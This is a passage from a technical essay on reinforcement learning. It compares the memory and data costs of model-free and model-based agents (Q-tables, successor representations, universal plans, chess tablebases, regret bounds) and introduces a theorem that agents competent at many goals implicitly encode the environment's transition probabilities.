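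Bechtel's argument is persuasive if a representation is a state that guides behaviour because it stands in for something. Even then, the governor represents only the engine's present speed. No part of it predicts how much the engine will accelerate if the valve opens. Someone who examined the linkage could work out the valve opening for each speed, which is the governor's policy, but not how the engine responds. The same governor would fit an engine with a heavy or light flywheel, though it might regulate one of them badly.

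### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Many recent robots, like Brooks's, act without a separate dynamics model or planner. A single trained network maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements. Unlike Brooks's layers, these networks learn from large collections of demonstrations, and their internal activations are complex representations that no designer specified.

Zhu contrasts such policies with "world-action models", which learn to predict future observations and actions together. The two approaches estimate different parts of the same probability distribution. Suppose that a demonstrator in the three-state environment chooses L in state 1 nine times out of ten. The joint probabilities of each action and next state are then as follows:

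| Action in state 1 | Next state 2 | Next state 3 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| R | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A policy trained to imitate the demonstrator needs only the row totals, 0.9 and 0.1. A joint model learns all four numbers, and dividing 0.72 by 0.9 gives the transition probability of 0.8. The table also gives the probability that the demonstrator chose L if the next state was 2, which is 0.72 / 0.77 = 0.94. An inverse dynamics model infers actions from their results in this way.

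If the demonstrator always chose L, the row for R would contain only zeros and the joint model would learn nothing about where R leads. Skilled demonstrators seldom make bad moves, so a joint model trained only on their data may be unreliable for the actions a planner most needs to rule out. MuZero's model was similarly unreliable for actions its own policy rarely chose.

Joint models can learn how scenes change from ordinary videos, which are plentiful, while a policy that learns by imitation needs recordings labelled with actions. In *WorldVLA* (Cen and colleagues, 2025), a network trained to predict both images and actions did better on simulated manipulation tasks than a similar network trained on actions alone. Predicting images may have helped by teaching the network more useful features of the scene, so the result doesn't show that the robot benefited from planning with a model.

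A policy without a separate dynamics model can still take the dynamics into account. Zhu notes that past transitions can help an agent in an unfamiliar environment even if it observes the full state, because they are evidence of how that environment works. Suppose L has led to state 2 only twice in the last ten tries. A policy that takes its history as input could switch to R, whereas a fixed Q-table or Brooks-style reflex would keep choosing L. To switch, the policy has to retain from step to step some information about the transition probabilities, whether or not anyone designed a part to store it.

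## How tables grow with the number of goals and environments

An agent without a model has to store an answer for every situation where it might have to choose. This takes little memory for one reward in one environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, a Q-table has 100 entries, compared with 2,000 for the transition function. But a Q-table fits only one reward and one set of transition probabilities, so an agent that faces many goals or environments needs many tables.

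### When tables outgrow the model

With S states and A actions, a Q-table has SA entries and the transition function has S²A. Storing one Q-table per goal therefore takes less memory than storing the transition function until the number of goals reaches S, and more once it exceeds S. With 20 states and 5 actions, an agent that can head for any state needs 20 tables of 100 entries each, for a total of 2,000, the same number as in the transition function. Strehl and Li's memory test for model-free learning requires memory to grow more slowly than S²A, so a learner with a table for every goal state fails it.

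Those tables can also contain the same information as the transition function. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 when it enters the goal state, and the task then ends. With a discount factor of 0, the entry for goal g would be P(g | s, a), the probability of reaching g in one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the entries also include slower routes. An outsider can still recover the probabilities by solving the Bellman equations for all the goals together, as with Q-tables for several rewards, if the tables give enough independent equations.

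The S²A figure includes an entry for every possible next state from each state-action pair. In a deterministic environment, a model needs only one next state per pair. That is 100 entries in the example, so two Q-tables are larger than the model. If each action can lead to at most N states, the model can list those states and their probabilities using at most 2N numbers per pair. Q-tables for more than 2N goals are then larger than the model.

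### Learning about every goal at once

A learner with a table for each goal can use the same experience for all of them, because where an action leads doesn't depend on what the agent was trying to do. If the agent takes L in state 1 to reach state 2 and ends up in state 3, it has failed at its goal but has learned something about how to reach state 3. After each transition, it can update one entry in every table:

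Q_g(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q_g(s, a) + α × [ 1 if s' = g, otherwise γ max_b Q_g(s', b) ]

*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) introduced an algorithm of this kind, DG-learning, for goals that change while the agent is operating. Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* describes it as analogous to Q-learning but designed for tasks where the agent must reach a particular situation as soon as possible. In a moderately large artificial environment with random outcomes, DG-learning did better than Q-learning and transferred knowledge well from one goal to another. Kaelbling also applied relaxation, a standard shortest-path method that reduces the estimated distance between two places whenever a route through a third is shorter.

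A table still has no entries for a goal the agent has never learned about. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the separate tables with a single function V(s, g; θ) of the state s and goal g, where θ is a set of adjustable parameters, such as neural network weights. The training method splits the observed values into one vector for each state and one for each goal, which combine to give back the value. If vectors of five numbers were enough for Q-values, 100 state-action pairs and 20 goals would need 600 numbers instead of 2,000. Schaul and colleagues showed that such a function can give useful values for goals absent from its training data.

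*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) attributes this kind of generalisation to the function's ability to interpolate between task descriptions. Interpolation works if similar descriptions call for similar actions. If a wall separates two neighbouring squares of a maze, the best routes to them may be very different, and the function has to learn about the wall from data.

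Reaching a state is also a narrow kind of goal. An agent that must handle any reward function has infinitely many to prepare for. Even if the reward for entering each state can only be 0 or 1, 20 states allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 reward functions, and a Q-table for each would take about 105 million entries in total. A planner would need only the 2,000 transition probabilities and the current reward function. The agent could save memory by storing policies instead, since many reward functions have the same optimal policy, but it would still have to work out which policy suits a new reward function, which is the problem a planner solves.

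### The successor representation

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed an intermediate solution, the successor representation. It stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state, and leaves the rewards out. For a fixed policy, M(s, x) is the expected number of visits to state x by an agent that starts in state s, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ:

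M(s, x) = Σ_t γᵗ × P(the agent is in x after t steps | it starts in s)

The sum starts at t = 0, so the present state counts as one visit. For an agent that always takes L in the three-state environment, the successor representation has nine entries:

| Starting state | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Visits to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.263 | 3.789 | 0.947 |
| 2 | 4.737 | 4.411 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 4.737 | 3.411 | 1.853 |

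To find the value of a state under this policy, the agent multiplies the discounted future visits to each state by the reward for entering it and adds up the results. It then divides the sum by γ, because the reward for entering a state is discounted by one step less than the visit. With a reward of 1 for entering state 2, state 1 is worth 3.789 / 0.9 = 4.21, as before. If the reward moves to state 3, the agent can immediately calculate that its policy is now worth only 0.947 / 0.9 = 1.05.

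An agent can learn M without storing transition probabilities. The note *Successor Representations* explains that the agent can use an ordinary Bellman update, with visits to a given state in place of rewards. Each column of the table is therefore a value function, and the agent can learn it in much the same way as any other. Dayan originally introduced M to help an agent generalise between states that lead to similar places, and he illustrated this with a navigation task.

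However, the values are correct only for the policy that M describes. After the reward moves, the best policy is worth 2.63 in state 1, but M gives 1.05, the value of continuing to take L. A version that also has a row for each action gives 1.35 for taking R once and L afterwards, so the agent switches to R. But these values still assume the old policy after the first step, so the agent could still choose badly if a new reward required different actions in several states.

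The successor representation also determines the transition probabilities under its policy. Every visit is either the present one or comes after the next step, so in matrix form

M = I + γ P_π M, and therefore P_π = (I − M⁻¹) / γ

where I is the identity matrix and P_π contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the policy. For state 1, removing the present visit and dividing by 0.9 leaves 4.737, 4.211 and 1.053. The only way to get these numbers from the rows of the table is to take 0.8 of the row for state 2 and 0.2 of the row for state 3, which are the probabilities for L. Even the discount factor is recoverable, since every row adds up to 1 / (1 − γ) = 10.

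Whether this counts as a world model depends on which version the agent stores. The table above doesn't record where R leads, so it describes only the agent's own behaviour in the environment. The version with a row for each state and action determines the entire transition function, because the row for every action is a mixture of the same known rows. That version is a world model in the sense that the transition function can be recovered from it, but the agent doesn't use it to predict the next state or to search through possible actions. Lehnert and Littman (2019) place successor features, a close relative, between the model-free and model-based categories in their title, *Successor Features Combine Elements Of Model-free And Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

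The counts for 20 states and 5 actions are as follows:

| What the agent stores | Number of entries | For 20 states and 5 actions |
|---|---|---|
| One Q-table | SA | 100 |
| Successor representation of one policy | S² | 400 |
| The same with a row for each action | S²A | 2,000 |
| Q-tables for every goal state | S²A | 2,000 |
| Transition function | S²A | 2,000 |
| Q-tables for every reward of 0 or 1 on states | 2ˢ × SA | 104,857,600 |

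### Many environments

Memory can grow even faster when the environment varies. Suppose it has d features that can each be on or off independently, such as doors that are open or locked. An agent that knows which doors are open can use a different Q-table for each of the 2ᵈ combinations. With 20 states and 5 actions, 10 doors require 1,024 tables and 102,400 entries, and 20 doors require about 105 million entries.

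A factored model stores the effect of each feature separately. If a door changes the outcome of only two state-action pairs, one on each side, the model needs 40 extra probabilities per door. It stores 2,400 probabilities for 10 doors and 2,800 for 20.

Q-values are harder to split up by door, because the value of opening one door can depend on which others are open. If two doors in a row block the only way to a goal, opening one is worthless unless the other is open. If each door is on a different route, opening the second may add little once the first is open. The planner computes the values it needs instead of storing one for each combination, but this takes time. The saving also depends on the doors having separate effects. If the outcome of one action depended on all d features in an arbitrary way, the model would need 2ᵈ sets of probabilities for that action too.

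An agent that isn't told which environment it is in has to infer it from its past actions and the states that followed. A table then needs an entry for each possible history. With 5 actions and 20 possible next states, each step multiplies the number of histories by up to 100, so from a known starting state there can be a million histories after three steps and 10²⁰ after ten.

When the transition probabilities are fixed, the number of times each transition occurred gives all the evidence a history contains about them, so the order doesn't matter. Ten tries of L in state 1 can produce 1,024 different sequences of outcomes but only 11 different totals. An agent can therefore replace its history with its current state and at most 2,000 counts. Dividing each count by the total for its state and action gives an estimate of the transition function, so the natural way to shrink a table of histories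 is to keep a model.

An agent may need to remember much less if it already knows that only a few environments are possible. Suppose L leads to state 2 with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. Each arrival in state 2 multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each arrival in state 3 divides them by four. The agent only has to remember how many more times L has led to state 2 than to state 3.

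### The dispute over universal plans

Researchers in automated planning argued about the size of such tables in the late 1980s. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed that a planner work out in advance how a robot should react in each situation it might encounter, so that the robot could recover from unexpected events without stopping to plan. The planner built this "universal plan" from descriptions of what each action does, so it used a model, but the robot could run the finished plan without one.

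Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that the plans would be too big. A robot with n independent on-off sensors can find itself in 2ⁿ situations. Even if it only has to decide whether or not to act, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans. If the robot stores its plan as a circuit of two-input logic gates, of which there are 16 kinds, g gates can form at most 16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹ different circuits. For every plan to have its own circuit, g has to grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ. With 20 sensors, nearly all plans need at least about 31,000 gates, and with 30 sensors about 20 million.

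Ginsberg accepted that robots could use approximate plans for quick, unreflective tasks and could prepare for all reasonably likely events, but he doubted that they could prepare for everything. If a baby keeps moving the blocks a robot is trying to stack, for example, a sensible response might depend on where the baby is and even whose baby it is.

The count is correct for arbitrary plans, but useful plans are not arbitrary. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, pointed out that the same argument would make vision impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. He also discussed one of Ginsberg's examples, stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". Ginsberg considered this hard for a universal plan because the blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements.

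Chapman's program Blockhead solves a more general version, copying any stack of labelled blocks. Its simulated visual system keeps a few markers on the scene, moves them on command and reports what is under them. A control circuit finds the bottom block of the stack to copy, then finds another block with the same label. It moves anything on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place and repeats the process for the next block up in the original stack. The circuit has 152 gates. With 45 blocks there are about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them.

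Blockhead is a good reply to the claim that the number of situations determines the size of the plan. But its 152 gates don't include the visual system, and Ginsberg had already noted that a plan can be small if the sensors supply information close to the answer. Blockhead also stores the positions of its markers, while a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense depends only on the current sensor readings. The task is also easier because Blockhead can move unwanted blocks to the table without considering whether another order would take fewer moves.

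Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, replied that universal plans trade memory for speed. In a second reply, *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) calculated that a plan for w situations should on average grow in proportion to w / log w, which is still exponential in the number of sensors. But his own plans for stacking N blocks grew only as N³, although the number of situations was about Nᴺ. For nine blocks, N³ is 729 and Nᴺ is about 387 million. The plans were small because they used variables, which let a single rule, such as "clear whatever is on top of the block you need", cover every block.

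Jonsson and Backstrom proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* that some highly structured problems have no universal plan that is both small and fast, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. A plan is small and fast if its memory and computing time grow only as a polynomial in the size of the problem's description. In the problems they used, each action has at most two preconditions, and every solvable case has a short solution. Their proof turns logical formulas into planning problems. An agent sets each variable to true or false once, then ticks off each condition that its choices satisfy. It can reach the goal only if some set of choices satisfies the whole formula. A small, fast plan that covered all such starting situations would therefore give a quick way to tell whether a formula can be satisfied, which computer scientists believe doesn't exist.

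These problems have compact rules, but no policy that always succeeds is both small and fast. Dropping either the size or speed requirement makes the problem easy. A huge decision tree can store the right action for each situation and find it quickly. The robot can instead run a planner before every step, which needs little memory but may take a very long time. This small, slow solution relies on a model, because the planner needs a description of the available actions.

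Jonsson and Backstrom also report Bart Selman's result that, under a similar assumption, some block-stacking goals have no small, fast universal plan that always uses the fewest moves. Blockhead doesn't contradict this, because it only has to finish the stack. So Ginsberg was wrong that a large number of situations makes a universal plan impractical, but Schoppers and Chapman's examples don't show that structure generally makes such plans small.

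### Chess endgame tables

Chess programs already use endgame tablebases, which store the result of perfect play for every position with up to a given number of pieces. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that the Syzygy tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions with seven pieces in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. Compression exploits a great deal of structure, but the tables still grow as pieces are added. There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, 90 times as many as with seven, so a complete set would take up about 1,650 terabytes at the same number of bits per position.

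The chess server Lichess has put part of this set online. Lichess' *Op1* explains that these tables cover positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. They contain about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions and take up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). That is only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but it includes roughly half of those that players reach in real games, so storing the likely situations can cover much of what comes up in play, as Ginsberg had allowed. Lichess considers the full set "not on the horizon". Replying to Nordlandia (2026), in *Tablebase suggestion*, a forum user called syzygy estimated that computing the largest tables without pawns would take at least 37.2 terabytes of shared working memory, at one byte per position.

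These tables store an outcome or a distance to a decisive event for each position, not a value for each move, so they correspond to V rather than Q. A program can't choose a move from the entry for its current position alone. It uses the rules of chess to generate the legal moves, then looks up the positions they lead to. The people who built the tables also used the rules, working backwards from checkmate and other known wins. The rules are a complete model of how the pieces move, and they take up a tiny fraction of the space the tables do.

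## What learning without a model costs in data

People who build chess tables already know the rules, but an agent that doesn't know how its environment works has to learn by acting, so it needs data as well as memory. Researchers have long suspected that model-free agents need more experience, because a model-based learner records where each action led, while a Q-learner uses each transition only to adjust one number. In finite tables, the best model-free methods have almost closed this gap. The gap is larger when the environment is too big for a table, or when the agent has to prepare for rewards it hasn't seen.

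### Sample complexity and regret

Sample complexity is the number of transitions or episodes a learner needs before its values or its policy are, with high probability, within ε of optimal. Regret over time is the total reward the agent loses while it learns. If episode k starts in state s_k and the agent follows policy π_k, the regret after K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σ_k [ V(s_k) − V_πk(s_k) ]

If each episode starts in state 1 of the three-state environment and lasts one step, choosing R instead of L earns 0.3 less reward on average. An agent that chooses R in 50 episodes therefore has a regret of 15 from those choices. The theorem on goals instead uses "regret" to mean the failure rate of an agent that has finished learning.

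How much data the agent needs also depends on how it gets that data. With a simulator, it can pick any state and action and see a sampled next state, whereas online it must reach a state before it can study it. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) note in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* that a simulator removes the exploration problem, since querying all states and actions equally often is enough for the most efficient algorithm.

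### With a simulator

The obvious model-based method is to query every state-action pair n times, use the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities, and solve the Bellman equation. This is called the plug-in method. Its sample complexity is minimax optimal, which means that no method can guarantee the same accuracy in every environment of a given size with substantially less data. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples is

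S × A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) credit the lower limit to Azar and colleagues (2013). They credit the proofs that model-based learning reaches this limit to later work, including a 2020 paper by Agarwal and colleagues.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Its cube appears in the formula because a small error in one probability can have a large effect on value. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent stays there with probability p and otherwise moves permanently to a state with no reward. The first state's value is 1 / (1 − γp). With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.963, the values in Li and colleagues' hardest example, this is 7.5, and an error of 0.001 in p changes it by about 0.05. Estimating the value with a standard error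 of 0.1 takes about 9,100 tries. With γ = 0.99, the corresponding p is 0.9966, and the same accuracy takes about 10.4 million tries, more than 1,100 times as many for a horizon ten times as long.

The number of samples grows with SA, although the transition function has S²A entries. With 1,000 states and a few hundred tries per state-action pair, the plug-in method may estimate most of a pair's next-state probabilities as zero. It can still plan well because it needs only an accurate average of one value function over the next states, and errors in individual probabilities largely cancel in that average.

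Plain Q-learning needs more data. Li and colleagues proved that its sample complexity grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), instead of the third, and that this can't be improved for standard step sizes. It therefore needs about 10 times as much data when γ is 0.9 and about 100 times as much when γ is 0.99. The gap disappears when each state has only one action, which suggests that the maximum in the Q-learning target causes it.

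Their proof uses an environment with the paying state described above, but with two actions that have exactly the same effect. The two entries should be equal, but random outcomes push them apart, and the target always uses the larger. Suppose the larger entry is on average 0.1 above the mean of the two. The next update passes this excess back into both entries, so with a constant step size the average error e settles where

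e = γp × (e + 0.1)

This gives an error of 0.65 for γ = 0.9 and 7.4 for γ = 0.99. A planner that estimated p separately for each action would also favour the luckier one, but it would overestimate the value by only about half a standard error.

A rough calculation shows where the fourth power comes from. Let h be the effective horizon and α the step size. The rewarding state is worth about h and the agent leaves it with probability about 1/h, so the variance of a single target is about h² × 1/h = h. Averaging with step size α reduces this variance to about αh, which leaves a gap of about √(αh) between the two entries. Feedback multiplies this error by h, so keeping it below ε requires α to be at most about ε²/h³. The effect of the table's starting values takes about h/α updates to fade, which is about h⁴/ε² updates at the largest allowed α.

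Wainwright showed in 2019 that variance reduction removes the extra factor of h. The learner keeps a fixed reference estimate of each state's value and averages it over many next states for each action. It then needs new samples only to estimate how the current values differ from the reference. In the example with γ = 0.9, an ordinary target varies by 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, depending on whether the agent stays in the paying state. With a reference value of 7.4, the remaining part to estimate varies by only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The learner stores a few extra numbers for each state and action, but no transition probabilities, and its sample complexity matches that of the plug-in method.

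### Learning online

Without a simulator, a learner that explores badly may never collect the data it needs. Suppose an agent must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row to get any reward, and one mistake ends its chances for that episode. An agent that starts with a table of zeros and chooses at random would succeed about once in a million episodes. Q-learners usually explore by taking occasional random actions, and Jin and colleagues show that regret under this method can grow exponentially with episode length.

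Jin and colleagues solved this problem by making the Q-learner optimistic. Every entry starts at H, the number of steps in an episode and the largest possible return. Each update adds a bonus to the target, proportional to 1/√t after t tries of that action. The agent always takes the action with the highest entry, so it tries unfamiliar actions until their entries fall. The step size on the tth try is (H + 1) / (H + t), which gives recent targets more weight. With H = 10, the latest ten of 100 targets carry about two-thirds of the weight, compared with a tenth in a plain average. Early targets rely on poor estimates of later states, and they found that giving these targets less weight was essential to avoid regret that grows exponentially with H.

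The table compares the main results, which allow the transition probabilities to differ from one step of an episode to the next. T = HK is the total number of steps, and the regret column gives the leading term for large T. The column omits constants and, in all but the last two rows, logarithmic factors.

| Method | Learns a model? | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic Q-learning, simple bonus | No | √(H⁴SAT) |
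| Optimistic Q-learning, bonus based on variance | No | √(H³SAT) |
| UCB-Advantage | No | √(H²SAT) |
| UCBVI | Yes | √(H²SAT) |
| MORE-UCBVI | Yes | √(H²SAT) |
| Lower bound for any method | | √(H²SAT) |

The lower bound applies to model-based methods too, and Jin and colleagues came within a factor of √H of it. *Almost Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Reference-Advantage Decomposition* (2020) removed that factor with UCB-Advantage, which combines optimism with a reference value function like the one used in variance reduction. Model-free learning can therefore match the best model-based rate up to logarithmic factors while using less memory.

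However, these rates apply only after a burn-in, during which other terms dominate the regret. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) explains that even a modest extra term can cause a long burn-in. The full bound for Jin and colleagues' better bonus is √(H³SAT) + √(H⁹S³A³), so the first term is larger only when T exceeds H⁶S²A². With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, this threshold is 10 billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

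UCB-Advantage also has a long burn-in. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that it needs more than S⁶A⁴ samples before its regret is optimal, which is 40 billion for 20 states and 5 actions. This is partly because it waits for about SAH⁶ visits to a state before fixing that state's reference value. The paper's own algorithm, also model-free, shortens the burn-in by fixing the reference value earlier. The model-based algorithm in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of episodes.

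In *Closing the Log Gap*, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) also removed the logarithmic factors, for large numbers of episodes. Their algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them, adding a bonus for unfamiliar actions. Earlier versions made the bonus large enough to keep every estimate optimistic with high probability, which added a logarithmic factor to the regret. Zamir and colleagues let that factor shrink as the agent gains experience and proved that the occasional underestimates add little regret. The best proven bounds are therefore slightly better for model-based learning, but nobody has shown that a model-free method couldn't match them.

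Another result suggests why the gap in tables is so small. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) treats environments whose transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode, and obtains regret with a leading term of √(SAK). Contextual bandits, where the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, have the same rate. So in the long run, unknown transitions don't add to the leading term of the regret when the agent is learning for a single reward. The burn-in term is still S⁸A³, or 3.2 trillion for 20 states and 5 actions, and the paper leaves open how much of it is necessary.

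### An exponential gap in factored environments

Tables treat every state as unrelated to every other. When an environment has too many states for a table, the learner needs some prior knowledge of its structure, and the form of that knowledge can greatly affect how many episodes it needs. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that a model-based learner can need exponentially fewer episodes than any model-free learner, under a new definition of "model-free".

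Strehl and Li's definition, based on memory, was designed for tables. Sun and colleagues instead define a model-free algorithm by what it can access. The algorithm receives a set G of functions, such as possible Q-functions. It can access a state x only through the state's G-profile, which is the list of values g(x, a) for every function g in G and every action a. Their definition covers optimistic Q-learning, Delayed Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly.

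The environments in the proof work like a combination lock. A state consists of the current time step and a row of d symbols, all initially 0. At each of the first d steps, the agent chooses −1 or +1, and that choice fills the next position in the row. The environment then compares the row with a secret sequence and replaces each wrong symbol with a 2. The agent gets a reward of 1 if there are no 2s and 0 otherwise. There are 2ᵈ possible secret sequences, and the learner knows everything about the environment except which one is correct.

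For example, suppose d = 3, the secret is +1, −1, +1 and the agent chooses +1, +1, −1. The final state is +1, 2, 2. A learner that can read this state and knows that each position changes independently can see that its last two choices were wrong, so it learns the whole secret from one episode.

The model-free learner gets a set G containing the optimal Q-function for each of the 2ᵈ possible secrets. These functions all use the same reward, so in the final state they all equal 1 if there are no 2s and 0 otherwise. A row with one mistake therefore has the same profile as a row with three, and the learner finds out only whether the whole sequence was right. To complete the proof, Sun and colleagues compare this environment with one in which any mistake turns every symbol into a 2. The profiles are the same in both environments, so a model-free learner must behave the same way in each. In the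 second, even a learner that sees the full state has to try sequences one by one, and there are 1,048,576 of them when d = 20.

The theorem applies to learners with this restricted access, and ordinary Q-tables aren't restricted this way. Sun and colleagues show that if G contains every function on a finite set of states, the profile always reveals the state. A tabular learner would still do badly at the lock, because it has a separate entry for each completed sequence. But a tabular model would have the same problem, since it would need to learn the result of each sequence separately. The model-based learner succeeds because its model treats the positions as changing independently.

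The comparison is fair in one respect, because both learners start from the same candidate environments. The model-based learner gets the candidates themselves, and the model-free learner gets their optimal Q-functions. But a practical Q-learner such as DQN also sees the state. Even if it saw only the values of the Q-functions its network can represent, those functions are so varied that it could probably recover most of the state from them, so the definition would hardly restrict it.

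Sun and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of G. They add Q-functions for 3d other rewards, each of which is 1 if a particular position in the final row is not a particular value (−1, 1 or 2). With d = 20, this makes the set 61 times as large. The profile then reveals the final row, and a model-free learner can solve the problem in a constant number of episodes. The added functions are values for other goals, but together they contain enough information for the learner to work out the transition function. The learner would still count as model-free under their definition, even if it used this information to identify the environment exactly. The definition is useful for proving that learners with restricted access need more data, but we can't use it to decide whether a learner has a model.

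The positive half of the theorem is also weaker than the example suggests. Sun and colleagues' algorithm for factored environments needs only polynomially many episodes, but its general upper bound for the lock with d = 20 is about 10¹⁷ episodes, far more than the million needed to try every sequence. The simple strategy of reading the 2s shows the advantage of a model much more clearly.

### Linear control

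In linear-quadratic control, the state is a list of n numbers, such as the positions and speeds of a machine's parts. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018), by Tu and Recht, found that the difference in sample complexity between the two kinds of method grows with the dimension. Sun and colleagues cite it to support the idea that model-based methods learn from more supervision.

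Consider a simplified case without noise, in which the agent follows a fixed policy and has to learn the long-run cost from each state. The next state is then a fixed matrix times the present state. Each transition gives the n coordinates of the next state, so n suitable transitions determine the matrix, and the agent can calculate the long-run costs from it. The long-run cost function is quadratic, with n(n + 1)/2 unknown coefficients, and a learner that works only with costs gets one equation for them from each transition. With n = 10, the model-based learner needs 10 transitions and the cost-only learner needs 55.

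This advantage comes from knowing that the dynamics are linear. Tu and Recht also compared only particular methods, so their result doesn't rule out a better model-free method.

### Preparing for any reward

The results so far assume that the agent is learning for one known goal. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jin and a different group of colleagues studied an agent that learns the reward only after exploring, and must then find a nearly optimal policy without further experience. They proved that every algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) raised this lower bound to H³S²A/ε² for environments whose transition probabilities can change during an episode, which matches the best known algorithms up to logarithmic factors. For one reward, the corresponding bound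 is H³SA/ε². Preparing for every reward therefore takes S times as many episodes, or 20 times as many with 20 states.

The agent needs more data because someone can choose the reward that makes its errors matter most. Suppose that an action leads to each of 20 states with probability 0.05, and the agent has tried it 100 times. If the reward is fixed in advance at 1 for ten of those states and 0 for the rest, the agent's estimate of the average reward has a standard error of 0.05. But if someone sees the agent's estimates and then rewards exactly the states whose probabilities it has overestimated, the error is about 0.17 on average. Reducing that to 0.05 takes about 12 times as many tries, and this factor grows in proportion to the number of states.

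If there are N possible rewards and they are fixed before exploration, the agent needs much less data. Zhang, Ma and Singla showed in 2020 that the amount needs to grow only with log N, which merely doubles when the number of rewards goes from 1,000 to a million. For each reward, the probability of a large error falls exponentially with the amount of data, so a modest increase makes all N estimates accurate at once. The same reasoning roughly explains the factor of S for arbitrary rewards, because there are 2ˢ ways to assign a reward of 0 or 1 to S states, and the logarithm of 2ˢ is proportional to S.

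Their algorithm was model-free, and Ridel and Cohen list the amount of data it needs as H⁵SA/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. An agent can therefore prepare for many rewards without a model and without the extra factor of S. Ridel and Cohen's own method estimates the transition probabilities and improves the dependence on H, needing about H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε. The S² term is the larger of the two unless ε is below 1/(SH), which is 0.005 for 20 states and 10 steps. An earlier algorithm had the same leading term, but its second term was so large that the leading term would dominate only if ε were below one billionth.

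### Data used and information kept

The reward-free bound is on the number of episodes the agent needs, not on what it remembers from them. So although the S²A in the bound is also the size of the transition function, this doesn't show that an agent prepared for any reward must have learned a model. Once the agent knows the reward, it can compute a single policy and delete everything else.

It is also impossible to tell from a finished agent whether it learned efficiently. A planner could compute its Q-values and then discard the probabilities it had estimated, leaving the same table that a Q-learner fills in with more data. An argument that a trained agent contains a model therefore has to start from what the agent can do after training, such as how many different goals it can pursue without further learning.

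## The theorem that agents able to pursue many goals contain a world model

Richens and colleagues assume that an agent does reasonably well at every goal in a large family, but they assume nothing about how it learned or what happens inside it. They prove that the agent's choices of action determine the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error.

### The goals and the agent

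The environment is a finite controlled Markov process in which every state can be reached from every other, and the agent always observes the current state.

A simple goal consists of a set of acceptable states or actions and one of three time conditions. "Now" means the agent must meet the goal on the current step, "Next" on the following step, and "Eventually" at any time from now on. A longer goal combines several simple goals as sub-goals in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. For example, "eventually take L in state 1, then be in state 2 next" has a depth of 2. The agent gets only one chance at a Next sub-goal, so if L leads to state 3, the agent fails the whole goal.

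A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is the depth of its longest alternative.

The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy that may use the whole history. Its failure rate, δ, is measured relative to the best possible policy for each goal. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.6, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it with probability at least 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The theorem requires the agent to meet this standard on every goal of depth n or less. Because the measure is relative, a goal that no policy can achieve doesn't count against the agent.

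### The error bound

Theorem 1 states that, for n greater than 1, the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

| P̂ − P | ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals in which the agent tries one transition N times. These goals have a depth of 2N + 1, so the bound is the same as

√( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) )

Apart from the factor 1 − δ, this is the standard error an outsider would get by watching N attempts at the transition and recording how often it happened. The error is largest when the transition's probability is 0.5 and zero for transitions that always or never happen.

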